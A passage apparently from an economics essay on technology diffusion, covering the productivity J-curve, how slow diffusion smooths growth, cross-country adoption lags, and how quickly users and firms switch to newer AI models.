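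| Year | Workers redesigning | Process capital at start of year | Goods made | Goods plus new process capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 91 | 101 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | 93 | 103 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 105 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 | 106 | 106 |

The official statistics count only the goods. By that measure, productivity falls by 5% in the first year and another 4% in the second, then rises by 2%, 7.5% and 6% in the next three. Plotted over time, the level of productivity forms a J, dipping and then climbing above where it started.

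Productivity never fell. The last column, which counts everything the workers produced, rises slowly from 100 to 106. The extra six units are a 20% return on the 30 units of capital that the company's workers spent time building, so true total factor productivity doesn't change. The official figures nevertheless show a slump and then a boom.

Counting the redesign as investment would remove the slump from the statistics, but customers would not get their extra goods any sooner. Because the redesign takes time, they have fewer goods than before for three years and no more than before in the fourth.

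If the redesign fails, the workers' time is lost, the company makes 95, 90, 90, 95 and 100 units in the five years, and the slump in the official figures is accurate. A statistician who valued the failed project at its cost would record 30 units of capital that didn't exist. David's point about firms losing money on approaches that fail matters here because nobody can tell during a slump how much of the spending will create anything.

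### The estimate of 15.9%

In the published version of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, apply this method to American data. When they add the uncounted investments that go with computer hardware and software, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 comes out 15.9% above the official level. On this estimate, the United States was still below the true line, roughly where the company in the example is in its second or third year. (At its lowest point, the company's true level is 10% above the official one.)

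The 15.9% correction, spread evenly over the 30 years after Solow's remark, would add about half a percentage point a year to total factor productivity growth. That is large compared with measured growth of 0.1% a year. But growth in 1988–96 was nearly two points below its 1950–72 rate, so the correction would make up only about a quarter of the shortfall.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use stock market valuations to estimate the value of this unrecorded investment. If a company owns $1 million of computers and nothing else, investors should value it at about $1 million. If investors consistently pay more than the computers are worth, the companies presumably own something valuable that comes with the computers but doesn't appear on the balance sheet.

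Syverson estimates that firms have about $12 of market value for every $1 of computers they own. The assumption of roughly $10 of uncounted assets per $1 of hardware rests on this estimate. Its standard error is $4, so the conventional margin of two standard errors gives a range of $4 to $20. Subtracting the $1 of hardware leaves between $3 and $19 of uncounted assets.

The method also assumes that share prices are right, at least on average, and that firms are competitive, so that a high valuation reflects useful assets and not monopoly profits. If well-run companies buy more computers, some of the $12 is the value of good management that they would have had anyway. Monopoly profits and good management would both make the estimate too high, while mispriced shares could make it too high or too low.

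Brynjolfsson and colleagues also assume that uncounted investment grows as fast as the recorded investment it accompanies, which strongly affects their growth figures. Official figures for computers adjust for quality, so a machine that is twice as fast can count as nearly twice as much investment. But a company probably doesn't do twice as much training because its new computers are twice as fast. If it doesn't, the method exaggerates how quickly uncounted investment grew, and therefore the gap in productivity.

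The direction of the correction seems reasonable for a period when companies were reorganising more each year, but the 15.9% estimate is far less certain than reporting it to one decimal place implies.

### How large the gains were

The economist Robert Gordon thinks no hidden investment is needed to explain the figures. He argues that computers raised productivity mostly in one burst between the mid-1990s and 2004, as offices replaced paper and filing cabinets with databases and the web, and that later devices changed entertainment and communication more than work. He considers the digital revolution smaller than the one that brought electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine.

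This fits the arithmetic of diffusion quite well, because one invention produces only one wave of growth. The dates are also plausible, since the burst began when many large computer sites had started to add servers but few had given up their mainframes. People who accept the J-curve would also expect a burst, but would think official figures probably exaggerated it. The two sides disagree more about what has happened since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that early investment in AI may be holding down measured growth again, while Gordon expects nothing of comparable size.

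In *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (2014), Daron Acemoglu and four co-authors raised a more specific objection. They studied American manufacturing industries that used computers heavily but did not make them. On some measures, productivity in these industries had grown somewhat faster than elsewhere, but not since the late 1990s. More surprisingly, their output had shrunk relative to the rest of manufacturing. Where productivity rose, it did so because employment had fallen even faster than output.

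That is not what one would expect if computers had greatly reduced costs, because lower costs should lead to lower prices and more sales. It also doesn't look much like the table above, where the company keeps all its workers and output recovers.

One reply is that manufacturing is the wrong place to look. Banks, insurers and other offices used computers heavily, and Bresnahan and Greenstein found some of them among the slowest to reorganise, so their gains should have come later. Retail and wholesale trade also contributed a good deal to the faster growth after 1995. Another reply is that industries with more computers also had more uncounted investment, so their true output was higher than measured. This may be correct, but the objection covers several decades, and the J-curve can lower measured growth for that long only if the investment is very large.

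The formula shows why. Suppose the economy grows by 2 to 3% a year and the cost of redesigning work doesn't fall relative to other costs. To reduce official growth by one percentage point a year for 20 years, uncounted investment would have to rise by at least 1% of output every year, reaching at least 15% of output by the end. That is more than American businesses' total recorded investment in buildings, equipment and software. The true requirement is even higher, because the growing stock of processes would add to sales throughout the period.

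David argues that mismeasurement, exaggerated expectations and a slow transition are compatible explanations for the weak growth, because a major new technology is likely to produce all three. Companies reorganise slowly, statisticians miss some of what companies build, and enthusiasts promise results too soon. This is probably the most accurate description of the computer's first decades in business, though it gives no way to tell how much of the weak growth each explains.

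## Many inventions at once: whether slow spread explains smooth national growth

The productivity figures that puzzled Solow combined the effect of computers with the effects of every other invention still spreading. Each invention produces a wave of growth, and national growth is the sum of waves that began in different years. This sum could be smooth even if inventions are much better in some years than in others.

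### Yearly shocks spread over many years

Suppose each year's inventions eventually raise national productivity by μ + ε percent, where μ is the average over all years and ε is a random shock that makes that year's inventions better or worse than average. The shocks are independent from year to year and have a standard deviation of σ.

If inventions took full effect immediately, growth in year t would be μ + ε_t, with a standard deviation of σ. Now suppose that each year's inventions take effect in equal parts over L years. Growth in any year then includes one part from each of the last L years' inventions:

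growth in year t = μ + (ε_t + ε_(t−1) + … + ε_(t−L+1))/L.

Good and bad years partly cancel out in this sum. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of L independent shocks added together is Lσ². Dividing the sum by L divides its variance by L², which leaves σ²/L. The standard deviation of growth is therefore

σ/√L.

When L is 16, growth varies a quarter as much as it would if inventions took effect at once. If μ and σ are both 2% and the shocks follow a bell curve, productivity would fall in about one year in six when inventions take effect at once. Spreading the effects over 16 years would keep growth between 1% and 3% in about 95% of years.

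The effects needn't arrive in equal parts to smooth growth, but a pure delay doesn't smooth it at all. For the ten-year logistic curve used earlier, the standard deviation of growth is σ√(b/6), or about 0.27σ, which is about the same as for an even spread over 14 years.

Slow spread also smooths growth less if good inventions come in clusters, as they might when one discovery makes several others possible. The shocks then tend to add up instead of cancelling.

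### Near-term and distant forecasts

Growth this year and growth next year share all but one of their L shocks. The difference between them has a standard deviation of √2·σ/L, which is 0.18 percentage points in the example, compared with 2.8 points when inventions take effect immediately. A forecaster could therefore predict next year's growth quite well by repeating this year's figure.

A better-informed forecaster, who knew the eventual effect of every existing invention, would be wrong only about future inventions. The table gives the standard deviation of this forecaster's error for the level of productivity.

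| Years ahead | Immediate effects | Effects spread over 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 16 | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 19.0% |

Slow spread makes productivity much easier to predict over the next few years but hardly any easier over the next century. It delays each future invention's effect on productivity but doesn't reduce its eventual size. Once the next 50 years' inventions have all finished spreading, their combined effect has a standard deviation of σ√50, or 14.1%, whatever the value of L. Productivity can therefore grow steadily for several decades even though its level in the distant future is very uncertain.

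### Rotemberg's simulated economy

Actual growth is much less smooth than in this example, because output falls in recessions and rises quickly in booms. Economists usually separate GDP into a smooth trend and a cycle of temporary deviations from it. In 1986 Edward Prescott argued that random technical progress could cause much of the cycle as well as the trend. He treated technology as nearly a random walk, in which each shock takes full effect at once and then lasts. In his model, these shocks produced fluctuations around the trend about as large as the actual ones.

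Prescott chose this process because it resembled the quarterly movements of measured total factor productivity. But this measure can change for other reasons, such as employees working harder in a boom.

Rotemberg (2002), in *Stochastic Technical Progress, Nearly Smooth Trends and Distinct Business Cycles*, tested whether technology could instead drive long-term growth while having almost nothing to do with the business cycle. Following Mansfield, he lets innovations diffuse slowly. A technology shock has a negligible effect at first, then growth speeds up for years and peaks after about 60 quarters (15 years). A typical quarter's shock eventually changes GDP by 1.1%. Four independent shocks of this size combine to about 2.2% a year, close to the σ of 2% in the example above.

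In his model, news of future improvements makes people feel richer, so they consume more and work less before the improvements arrive. In the simplest version, output initially falls by about 2% of the eventual gain, which is too small a dip to make growth erratic. Even in the least smooth version, growth typically changes from one quarter to the next by only about a twenty-fifth as much as actual US GDP growth does.

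To make the series more realistic, Rotemberg added temporary disturbances that resemble American business cycles and almost disappear within four years. He generated 500 artificial histories, each about 51 years long, and removed a smooth trend from each, as an economist would with real data. The detrended series had a correlation of about 0.94 with the temporary disturbances, but its quarterly changes had a correlation of only about 0.05 with the changes in output caused by technical progress.

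Removing the trend therefore removed nearly all of technology's effect. But changes in the fitted trend shared only 52 to 66% of their variation with changes caused by technical progress, depending on the version of the model. So even when technology spreads slowly and a smooth trend suits the data, the estimated trend gives only a rough history of technical progress.

Rotemberg's results show that random technical progress is compatible with smooth trend growth and a largely separate business cycle. He assumed that technology spreads slowly, so the results are not evidence that it spreads this slowly in the United States. He chose the 15-year peak to match a US GDP trend that he had already fitted with a method designed to produce smooth trends. If the trend was smooth for some other reason, he would probably still have made much the same assumption.

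Technologies that spread slowly can also have a large effect on the business cycle. In *Technology Innovation and Diffusion as Sources of Output and Asset Price Fluctuations*, Comin, Gertler and Santacreu (2009) assume that firms must spend money to make new technologies usable. When promising technologies appear, firms start spending and hiring straight away, and this outweighs people's wish to work less. They fit their model to American data from 1984 to mid-2008 and attribute 27% of the variation in output growth to these innovation shocks.

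The disagreement with Rotemberg is about what happens before a technology becomes useful. AT&T had to buy switches and print new directories before it could save on operators' wages. If many firms spend in this way at the same time, the economy can boom years before productivity improves.

### Looking for slow spread in the output figures

Rotemberg took his diffusion speed from GDP, but product data provide a more independent estimate. Jovanovic and Lach (1993), in *Diffusion Lags and Aggregate Fluctuations*, used American data on individual products and found that a new product realised only 4.3% of its potential market each year. At that steady rate, a product takes 23 years to fill its market, and spreading its effect evenly over those years would reduce the variation in growth to about a fifth of σ. Products also differed in quality, with a standard deviation equal to 56% of the average.

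Diffusion this slow should keep national growth rates correlated over many years. In the simple example, growth rates k years apart share L − k of their L shocks, so their correlation is 1 − k/L. If L is 16, the correlation is 0.94 between neighbouring years and still 0.5 between years eight apart.

But in the published version of their paper, *Product innovation and the business cycle* (1997), Jovanovic and Lach report that US output has less of this long-lasting persistence than their model predicts. They call this a puzzle. The model also predicts too little persistence over short periods, which is less surprising because the model leaves out other causes of booms and recessions.

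They were also surprised to find that the speed of diffusion has a minor role in the business cycle but a huge effect on the level of output. In the example with L at 16, an invention's effect arrives seven and a half years late on average. If productivity grows by 2% a year, it is therefore always about 14% lower than it would be with immediate effects, even though it grows at the same average rate.

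Averaging over many small inventions would also make growth smooth, even without lags. Suppose 100 new products a year together add 2% to productivity on average, and their contributions vary as much as the quality of Jovanovic and Lach's products. If the contributions are independent, yearly growth has a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points.

Data on whether growth persists from year to year could help distinguish averaging from slow spread, because with averaging alone, one year's growth doesn't help predict the next year's. Data on industries that depend on one or two large inventions would also help. Productivity in such an industry would jump if inventions took effect at once, but rise gradually if they spread slowly.

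The existing evidence suggests that national growth is smooth partly because inventions spread slowly and partly because the effects of many inventions average out. Steelmaking and factory power each changed over decades, although one invention was central to each change, so slow spread clearly smooths the effects of some large inventions. The weak long-run persistence in US output suggests that slow spread explains less of the smoothness of national growth than the product data alone would imply. If averaging already makes the yearly shocks small, slow spread can smooth growth only a little further.

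Statistical models of GNP have not settled whether slow spread explains smooth growth. Lippi and Reichlin (1994), in *Diffusion of Technical Change and the Decomposition of Output*, argue that the usual practice of modelling the trend as a random walk is inconsistent with interpreting the trend as productivity growth. In their alternative, the effect of each shock follows an S-shaped curve, as it would if technology diffused gradually.

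Their model is simpler than a standard model with a random-walk trend and fits postwar US data equally well. Slow diffusion and immediate effects are therefore both reasonable descriptions of the data. The discussion-paper version of *Diffusion of Technical Change and the Decomposition of Output* also reports that the cycle in their model varies very little compared with the trend. Some movements that Rotemberg treats as temporary would presumably belong to the trend in their model.

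These differences are hard to resolve with more output data. A related paper, *Diffusion of Technical Change and the Identification of the Trend Component*, proves that a series like GNP can be split into permanent and temporary parts with an arbitrary trend. Measuring how quickly technology spreads therefore requires evidence beyond GNP figures, such as records of the technologies themselves.

### How long technologies take to reach countries

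Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimate how long 15 major technologies took to reach 166 countries. They infer each country's starting date from the shape of its diffusion curve. Use of a technology tends to grow fastest soon after it arrives, so a country whose curve is still steep when other countries' curves have flattened probably started later.

Steam and motor ships show how large the differences can be. The first American steamboat patent dates from 1788. On these estimates, the United States adopted such ships for merchant shipping in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

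The average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39 years. These figures cover only the 65% of cases in which the method produced a plausible and reasonably precise estimate. The method often failed where the records began long after adoption, or where a civil war or decolonisation had disrupted a country's use of the technology.

Comin and Hobijn also found that a technology invented ten years later than another had an average lag 4.3 years shorter. The lags were already shrinking before 1950, so computers and postwar globalisation can't have started the trend. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, find a similar decline with 25 technologies and 139 countries. Their average lag is 42 years, and some of their estimates are as follows:

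| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Standard deviation across countries (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 | 49 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 73 | 35 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 33 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 24 |
| Basic oxygen furnaces | 1950 | 13 | 8 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 2 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 3 |

The last column matters more for smoothing world growth than the average lag, because only differences between countries' lags spread out a technology's effect. Telephones reached different countries decades apart, but most countries in the sample adopted personal computers within a few years of each other, so differences in arrival dates smooth world growth less than they used to.

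Inventions from the same period can reach a country at very different times. Aviation dates from 1903 and the electric steel furnace from 1907, but the average lag was 26 years for passenger aviation and 48 for the furnace. This spreads out the effect of a period's inventions on national growth, even if each one takes effect quickly once it arrives.

In Comin and Hobijn's model, each extra year of arrival lag also lowers a country's income per person by about 2%, so a country that adopts everything ten years later than the United States is about 18% poorer as a result. They estimate that differences in adoption lags account for at least a quarter of the income differences between countries.

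Adoption lags have shortened most in poor countries, but the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use technologies has widened. Comin and Mestieri measure intensity by how much of a technology a country uses, adjusted for its income and adoption date. Average intensity outside the West is 47% of the Western level, and the gap is larger for recent technologies than for old ones.

An earlier study with the same title, by Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), illustrates both changes. The curve for steam and motor ships in Indonesia is 131 years behind the British one, while the one for computers in Vietnam is only 11 years behind the American one. But the eventual gap in use relative to GDP is larger for the computers, at about fivefold, than for the ships, at about 2.5-fold.

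Comin and Mestieri Ferrer also calculate what happens when the rate of invention rises permanently, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. In their model, income takes about 120 years to complete half of its adjustment, compared with 14 years in the standard growth model, where the delay comes from building up capital. The result depends on how their model combines technologies to raise output. But unlike Rotemberg, they base diffusion on records of actual technologies, so the smoothness of GDP isn't built into the calculation. In their simulations, advanced economies take about a century to reach the modern growth rate of 2% a year, and developing economies take at least twice as long.

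## Replacing one AI model with another: days or weeks for existing users

A company that already uses an AI model over the internet can start using a better one on the day it comes out. Model replacement, which means switching an existing AI user or application to a newer model, requires no new equipment on the user's side and often no decision by the user. By comparison, the internet took six years on average to reach a country, the shortest lag in Comin and Mestieri's table.

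Most people who use a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, send their questions to a data centre, where the provider's computers run the model and return an answer. If the provider loads a different model onto those computers, the same website starts returning that model's answers. For users, a new model is therefore a disembodied improvement, and people with old chatbot accounts can use it as easily as people with new ones.

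How quickly a new model replaces an old one depends on who makes the switch. In a chat product, the provider picks the default model, and changing it moves everyone who hasn't chosen another. Developers name a model in each request their application sends to the provider, so the application normally stays on its old model until someone edits the name. An organisation can download an open-weight model, one whose maker publishes its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and run it on its own computers. Nobody outside the organisation can then update or withdraw that copy.

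### ChatGPT's change of default

GPT-4o powered ChatGPT from mid-2024 into 2025, according to *GPT-4o (May 2024)*, a page by the AI research group Epoch AI. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, made it ChatGPT's default and removed GPT-4o from the model menu. Most ChatGPT users got the new model within days without doing anything, whereas farmers in Iowa, where hybrid corn spread relatively quickly, took years to switch to it.

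Many users objected. Some had built routines around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmer manner. Within days, OpenAI let paying subscribers go back to it. If a tenth of all use had returned to the old model, the average would still have made 90% of its change in about a week. The remaining 10% would have come when those subscribers switched or OpenAI withdrew the old model again. Some people thought the new model was worse, so the cost formula's assumption that every user gains equally can be badly wrong.

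A provider that can switch everyone in a day doesn't necessarily do so often. Epoch AI combines over 50 tests of AI models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4o's November 2024 version scores 129 and GPT-5 scores 150. Several other models had passed GPT-4o in the meantime, and paying subscribers could choose some of them, but people who stayed with the default waited and then got the whole improvement at once. For them, the lag was close to a pure delay. (GPT-5's score comes from a setting in which it reasons at length before answering. ChatGPT didn't do that for every question, so the typical user probably gained less than 21 points.)

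### New models on OpenRouter

Applications switch models one at a time, and the best public evidence of how they switch comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to hundreds of models. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected daily counts of the tokens (words or pieces of words) each model processed between January 11 and April 11, 2025. He examined three releases from that period: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

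Use of each model jumped when it came out and settled within a few weeks. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly replaced an existing model, its predecessor Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose use fell as the new model's use grew. Use of comparable models from other companies did not obviously change. The two Gemini models seem to have added new use without taking much from existing models.

New models can gain a large share of tokens even if nobody switches from an old one. OpenRouter's traffic grew from around 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion during the three months Fradkin studied. If the original traffic had all stayed on old models and the growth had all gone to new ones, new models would have handled 80% of tokens by April. Japan's oxygen furnaces gained most of their share in the same way, though over ten years. The fall in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's use is therefore better evidence of replacement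 than any new model's share of tokens.

OpenRouter's customers are also unrepresentative. Much of the traffic comes from apps for programming or chatting with fictional characters, and the data leave out ChatGPT and some popular coding tools. Switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter because the same code can call any model. With only three releases to study, Fradkin can't rule out that something else, such as a large app joining OpenRouter, affected the figures.

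Even these customers didn't all move to the model with the best test scores. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Claude cost more ($3 per million tokens versus $1.25) and scored lower on a coding test (60% versus 73%). Fradkin suggests that the tests may miss some of what users value, or that coding tools worked better with Claude.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, extended this work to December 2025 and added data from Microsoft Azure, whose customers probably include more established companies. They again found that new Sonnet models mostly displaced older Sonnet models. The ten leading models on OpenRouter had held only 20% of the market four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier. These figures exaggerate the turnover because they cover only models that gained enough users to become leaders.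 But models this new could hardly lead the market if most use took years to shift to new models.

Demirer and colleagues also found that most tokens go to models well below the best available. Programmers use models close to the best, while translation and role-play apps use much weaker ones. In steel, average practice trailed best practice because old furnaces stayed in service, but a developer with an easy task may choose a small, cheap model that came out last week. Part of the gap between the models people use and the best available would remain even if everyone could switch instantly.

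The typical model in use has nevertheless improved quickly. Weighted by tokens, the median model's score on an intelligence index rose from 0.30 in January 2025 to 0.44 by the end of the year. The newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes these figures from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a later journal version of the paper by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis. The 2025 version gives GPT-4 a score of 0.24. If the two versions use the same scale, the typical token in January 2025 went to a model only somewhat better than GPT-4, which was released almost two years earlier.

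Some users stay with a model much longer than a few weeks. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, grouped OpenRouter's users by the month they started using a model. It tracked those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 and those who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro in June. For each model, about 40% were still using it in the fifth month. If users leave at a constant rate, half are gone in just under four months and 90% in a little over a year.

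These groups were unusually loyal, and people who started later left faster. Anyone who returned to the model at all counted as still using it, so some of the 40% may have moved most of their work elsewhere. Developers as a group therefore seem to shift much of their use early and the rest over months.

### Older open-weight models

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, sampled requests to open-weight models that commercial hosts run for their customers. Between October and December 2025, DeepSeek's older V3 and R1 models together received 32% of the requests in the comparison, against about 25% for the newer V3.2. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B also kept noticeable traffic, although Alibaba had released several newer models.

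Li and colleagues warn that this does not prove inertia, and that proof would require following users from each release date onwards. DeepSeek's figures, for example, could reflect either a fast or a slow switch. Epoch AI dates V3.2 to December 1, so it may have been available for only the last 31 of the quarter's 92 days. If total traffic was steady, 25% of the quarter's requests would then be three quarters of December's, which would mean users switched very fast. But DeepSeek had released an experimental V3.2 at the end of September. If the 25% includes that version, the older models kept their lead for months.

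*A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) provides monthly data on a year of requests that DeepSeek models dominated at first. The shares of R1 and a March 2025 version of V3 declined over the following months, while V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B became more prominent. Traffic also spread across more models, so no single successor replaced the early leaders.

Organisations that run models on their own machines have to install every update themselves. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) measured publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models. For about the first seven months, the leading version of the program kept pace with new releases, but after September 2025 old versions became much more prominent. The data cover versions of the program, not the models, and people who leave a machine open to the internet probably maintain it poorly. Still, the pattern illustrates how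 lags can spread out when each owner has to act and nobody can make them.

Researchers have a better reason to keep an old model, because it makes new results comparable with earlier ones. Even so, *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) finds that scientific papers use newer models for less time. A model's release date matters far more than its design. Two models of different types released in the same year have more similar lifespans than two of the same type released three years apart. This suggests that researchers drop a model mainly because better ones have appeared, and sooner when better ones appear more often.

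### Why developers wait

A developer who pays by the token has no money sunk in the old model, unlike the owner of an old furnace, and the new model often costs the same. Demirer and colleagues note that Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly identical prices. The main obstacle is the cost of switching.

The code change needed to switch models is usually small. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied public code on GitHub whose developers had moved away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had withdrawn. The median change touched two files and added 14 lines. An application that only sends prompts needed about six new lines. One with a fine-tuned model, which the developers have trained further on their own examples, needed nearly 700, because the extra training doesn't carry over to the new model.

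Checking the new model's behaviour can take much longer than changing the model name in the software. The new model may reject a setting that the old one accepted, or respond differently to the same prompt. A better overall score can also hide new mistakes. Suppose a company gets 10,000 customer questions a day, and the old model answers 9,000 correctly while the new one answers 9,200. The new model might correct 500 of the old one's mistakes but make 300 mistakes on questions the old one got right.

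Only 4.5% of the changes in Kim's sample mention a set of tests, so testing can't explain most of the delay there. Testing probably matters more to a bank or hospital, which may have validated its application with one model and have to repeat the work for another. A contract with a customer may also specify the model. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately young companies, so its data are little help in estimating how long these obligations delay a switch.

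A developer who faces such costs may be right to skip some releases. Let F be the cost of one switch. Suppose that for every month a developer keeps a model, the monthly loss from not having the newest one grows by g dollars. Switching every T months then costs, on average,

F/T + gT/2

a month. The first term is the cost of switching and the second is the loss from using an outdated model. The total is lowest when

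T = √(2F/g).

If a switch costs $5,000 and g is $400, the developer should switch every five months, and the model in use would be two and a half months behind on average. If validation raises the cost to $500,000, the best interval is 50 months and the average lag is 25 months. Since developers have different costs and start on different dates, they switch at different times, which spreads out the lag.

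### Retirement dates

Few providers would let a developer keep a model for 50 months. Combining Kim's shutdown dates with Epoch AI's release dates gives the following lifetimes:

| Model | Released | Shut down | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | October 2026 (planned) | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
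| o4-mini | April 2025 | October 2026 (planned) | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, though it may give as little as two weeks for previews. After the shutdown date, every request to the old model fails.

Kim estimates that developers made 82% of the changes in his sample after the shutdown. Of these, 27% came within a month and 55% within three months. Popular projects were no more likely to switch on time than obscure ones. Some failures were hard to notice because the code hid the error. For example, one application for identifying dog breeds identified every dog as a golden retriever.

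Kim excluded changes made more than 30 days before the retirement announcement, so his sample leaves out anyone who had already upgraded because the new model was better, and consists largely of people who were slow to upgrade. The 82% therefore doesn't show that most developers ignore new models until the old ones stop working. Many late changes were also harmless. Two people read through a sample of them and classified only 40% as repairs to a working application, and the rest as planned changes or tidying up.

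The shutdown date matters more for average practice than the date when developers repair their applications. A retired model's share of use drops to zero at once, because requests to it fail and produce no output. An application that stays broken for a month uses neither model during that time. Retirement therefore stops the slowest users from continuing with the old model for a long time, which nobody can do for open-weight models that people have downloaded.

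Firm shutdown dates also lead developers to switch models at around the same time. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, each with about 60 days' notice, developers made 25 times as many changes as in a typical earlier week. Google at first published only the earliest possible shutdown date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, then set a firm date and later postponed it. Developers moved away from that model at a nearly constant rate from February to July 2026, with no jump after the shutdown.

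Longer notice seems to help developers switch in time. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, an interface for building applications, only 13% of changes came after the shutdown, compared with 89% for Anthropic's retirements. But developers had to rewrite their code to leave the Assistants API, which would have encouraged them to plan ahead however much notice they got.

### Models that providers hold back

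A provider can also wait to release a trained model while it tests the model, adds safeguards or finds enough computing capacity. If everyone then gets the model on the same day, the wait delays progress without making it smoother.

A staged release makes the lag longer for some users than for others. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Partners in a programme called Project Glasswing were already using the model to find and fix bugs ahead of its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Early access gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers can use the same model.

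A model released to only a few partners can still affect many other people. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. People who run the repaired software benefit even if they have never used the model. Epoch AI takes the increase as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities in large numbers, although a count of disclosures can't show how many of them Mythos found.

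Cancelling a release makes progress less smooth. Suppose a provider plans three models, two months apart, each three points better than the last. If it withholds the second and releases the third on schedule, its users go four months without an improvement and then gain six points at once.

### Smooth progress from frequent releases

If existing users switch within weeks, slow adoption can do little to spread one model's effect over several years, so any smoothing has to come from frequent releases. Epoch AI counts 17 models that took the lead on its index after GPT-4, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 through June 2026. They held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, compared with 352 days for GPT-4.

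Epoch AI's scores give this sequence of leaders from GPT-5 onwards, counting only the best model when two came out on the same day:

| New leader | Released | Score | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 7, 2025 | 150.5 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | 153.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 11, 2025 | 154.7 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 | 1.1 |
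| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5, 2026 | 157.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23, 2026 | 161.3 | 3.4 |

Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. The uncertainty in each score is larger than any rise in the table, so some of these changes may not be real improvements. The overall trend is much clearer. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year.

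The rises in the table average 1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 1.1. If one comes every seven weeks and their sizes are independent, a year's releases add about 14 points, with a standard deviation of about 3. A single yearly release averaging 14 points, with the same ratio of standard deviation to mean as the rises in the table, would have a standard deviation of over 8 points. Averaging over many small inventions can make national productivity smooth in the same way.

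Over shorter periods, average model quality across users rises more unevenly if they finish switching before the next release. Suppose a model two points better comes out every seven weeks and everyone eventually adopts each one along a logistic curve. If use takes six weeks to go from 10% to 90%, adoption of one model overlaps with adoption of the next, and the average rises by between 0.2 and 0.4 points a week. If it takes two weeks, the average rises by 1.1 points a week at the fastest moment and hardly at all halfway between releases.

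Most users don't adopt every new leading model. Several models in the table are expensive versions that few applications need, and a new Claude model mostly replaces older Claude models. Suppose five providers each handle a fifth of all use, and each releases a model seven points better than its last twice a year, with all the release dates evenly spaced. Each user then gets two jumps of seven points a year, while the average for all users rises in ten jumps of 1.4 points. The average therefore changes more smoothly than any single user's experience, as it did when telephone exchanges converted city by city.

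The smoothing is weaker when one provider accounts for most use. If a provider with 60% of all use changed its default to a model 21 points better, the average would rise by almost 13 points in a few days, nearly a year's progress at the recent rate.

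## AI in firms: fast access and slower reorganisation

When a provider changes its default model, a company's employees get the new one overnight, but at first it improves only the work they already do with AI. If that work takes up 5% of the company's time and the new model makes it 20% quicker, the company immediately saves 1% of its time. If employees later use the same model for 30% of their work, with equal success, the saving can grow to 6%, but only as fast as the company reorganises its work.

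Four stages separate a model's release from higher output. Employees must get access to AI, they must use it regularly, the company must redesign work around it, and customers must get more or better products as a result. Most statistics cover only one of these stages, so the same company can count as an adopter in one survey and report no benefit in another.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analyse a longer set of questions that the Bureau added from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, around 10% of those in the sample, so the results could be biased if AI users were more or less likely than other businesses to respond.

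Between November and January, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Weighted by employment, the share was 32%, so the average adopter had about 2.1 times as many employees as the average non-adopter. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50 to 60% used AI.

The 32% counts all employees of firms that have adopted AI, including those who don't use it themselves. A company with 1,000 employees counts in full even if only its marketing department has adopted AI. Among adopters, 57% used AI in three or fewer functions. Sales and marketing was the most common function, followed by strategy and IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common.

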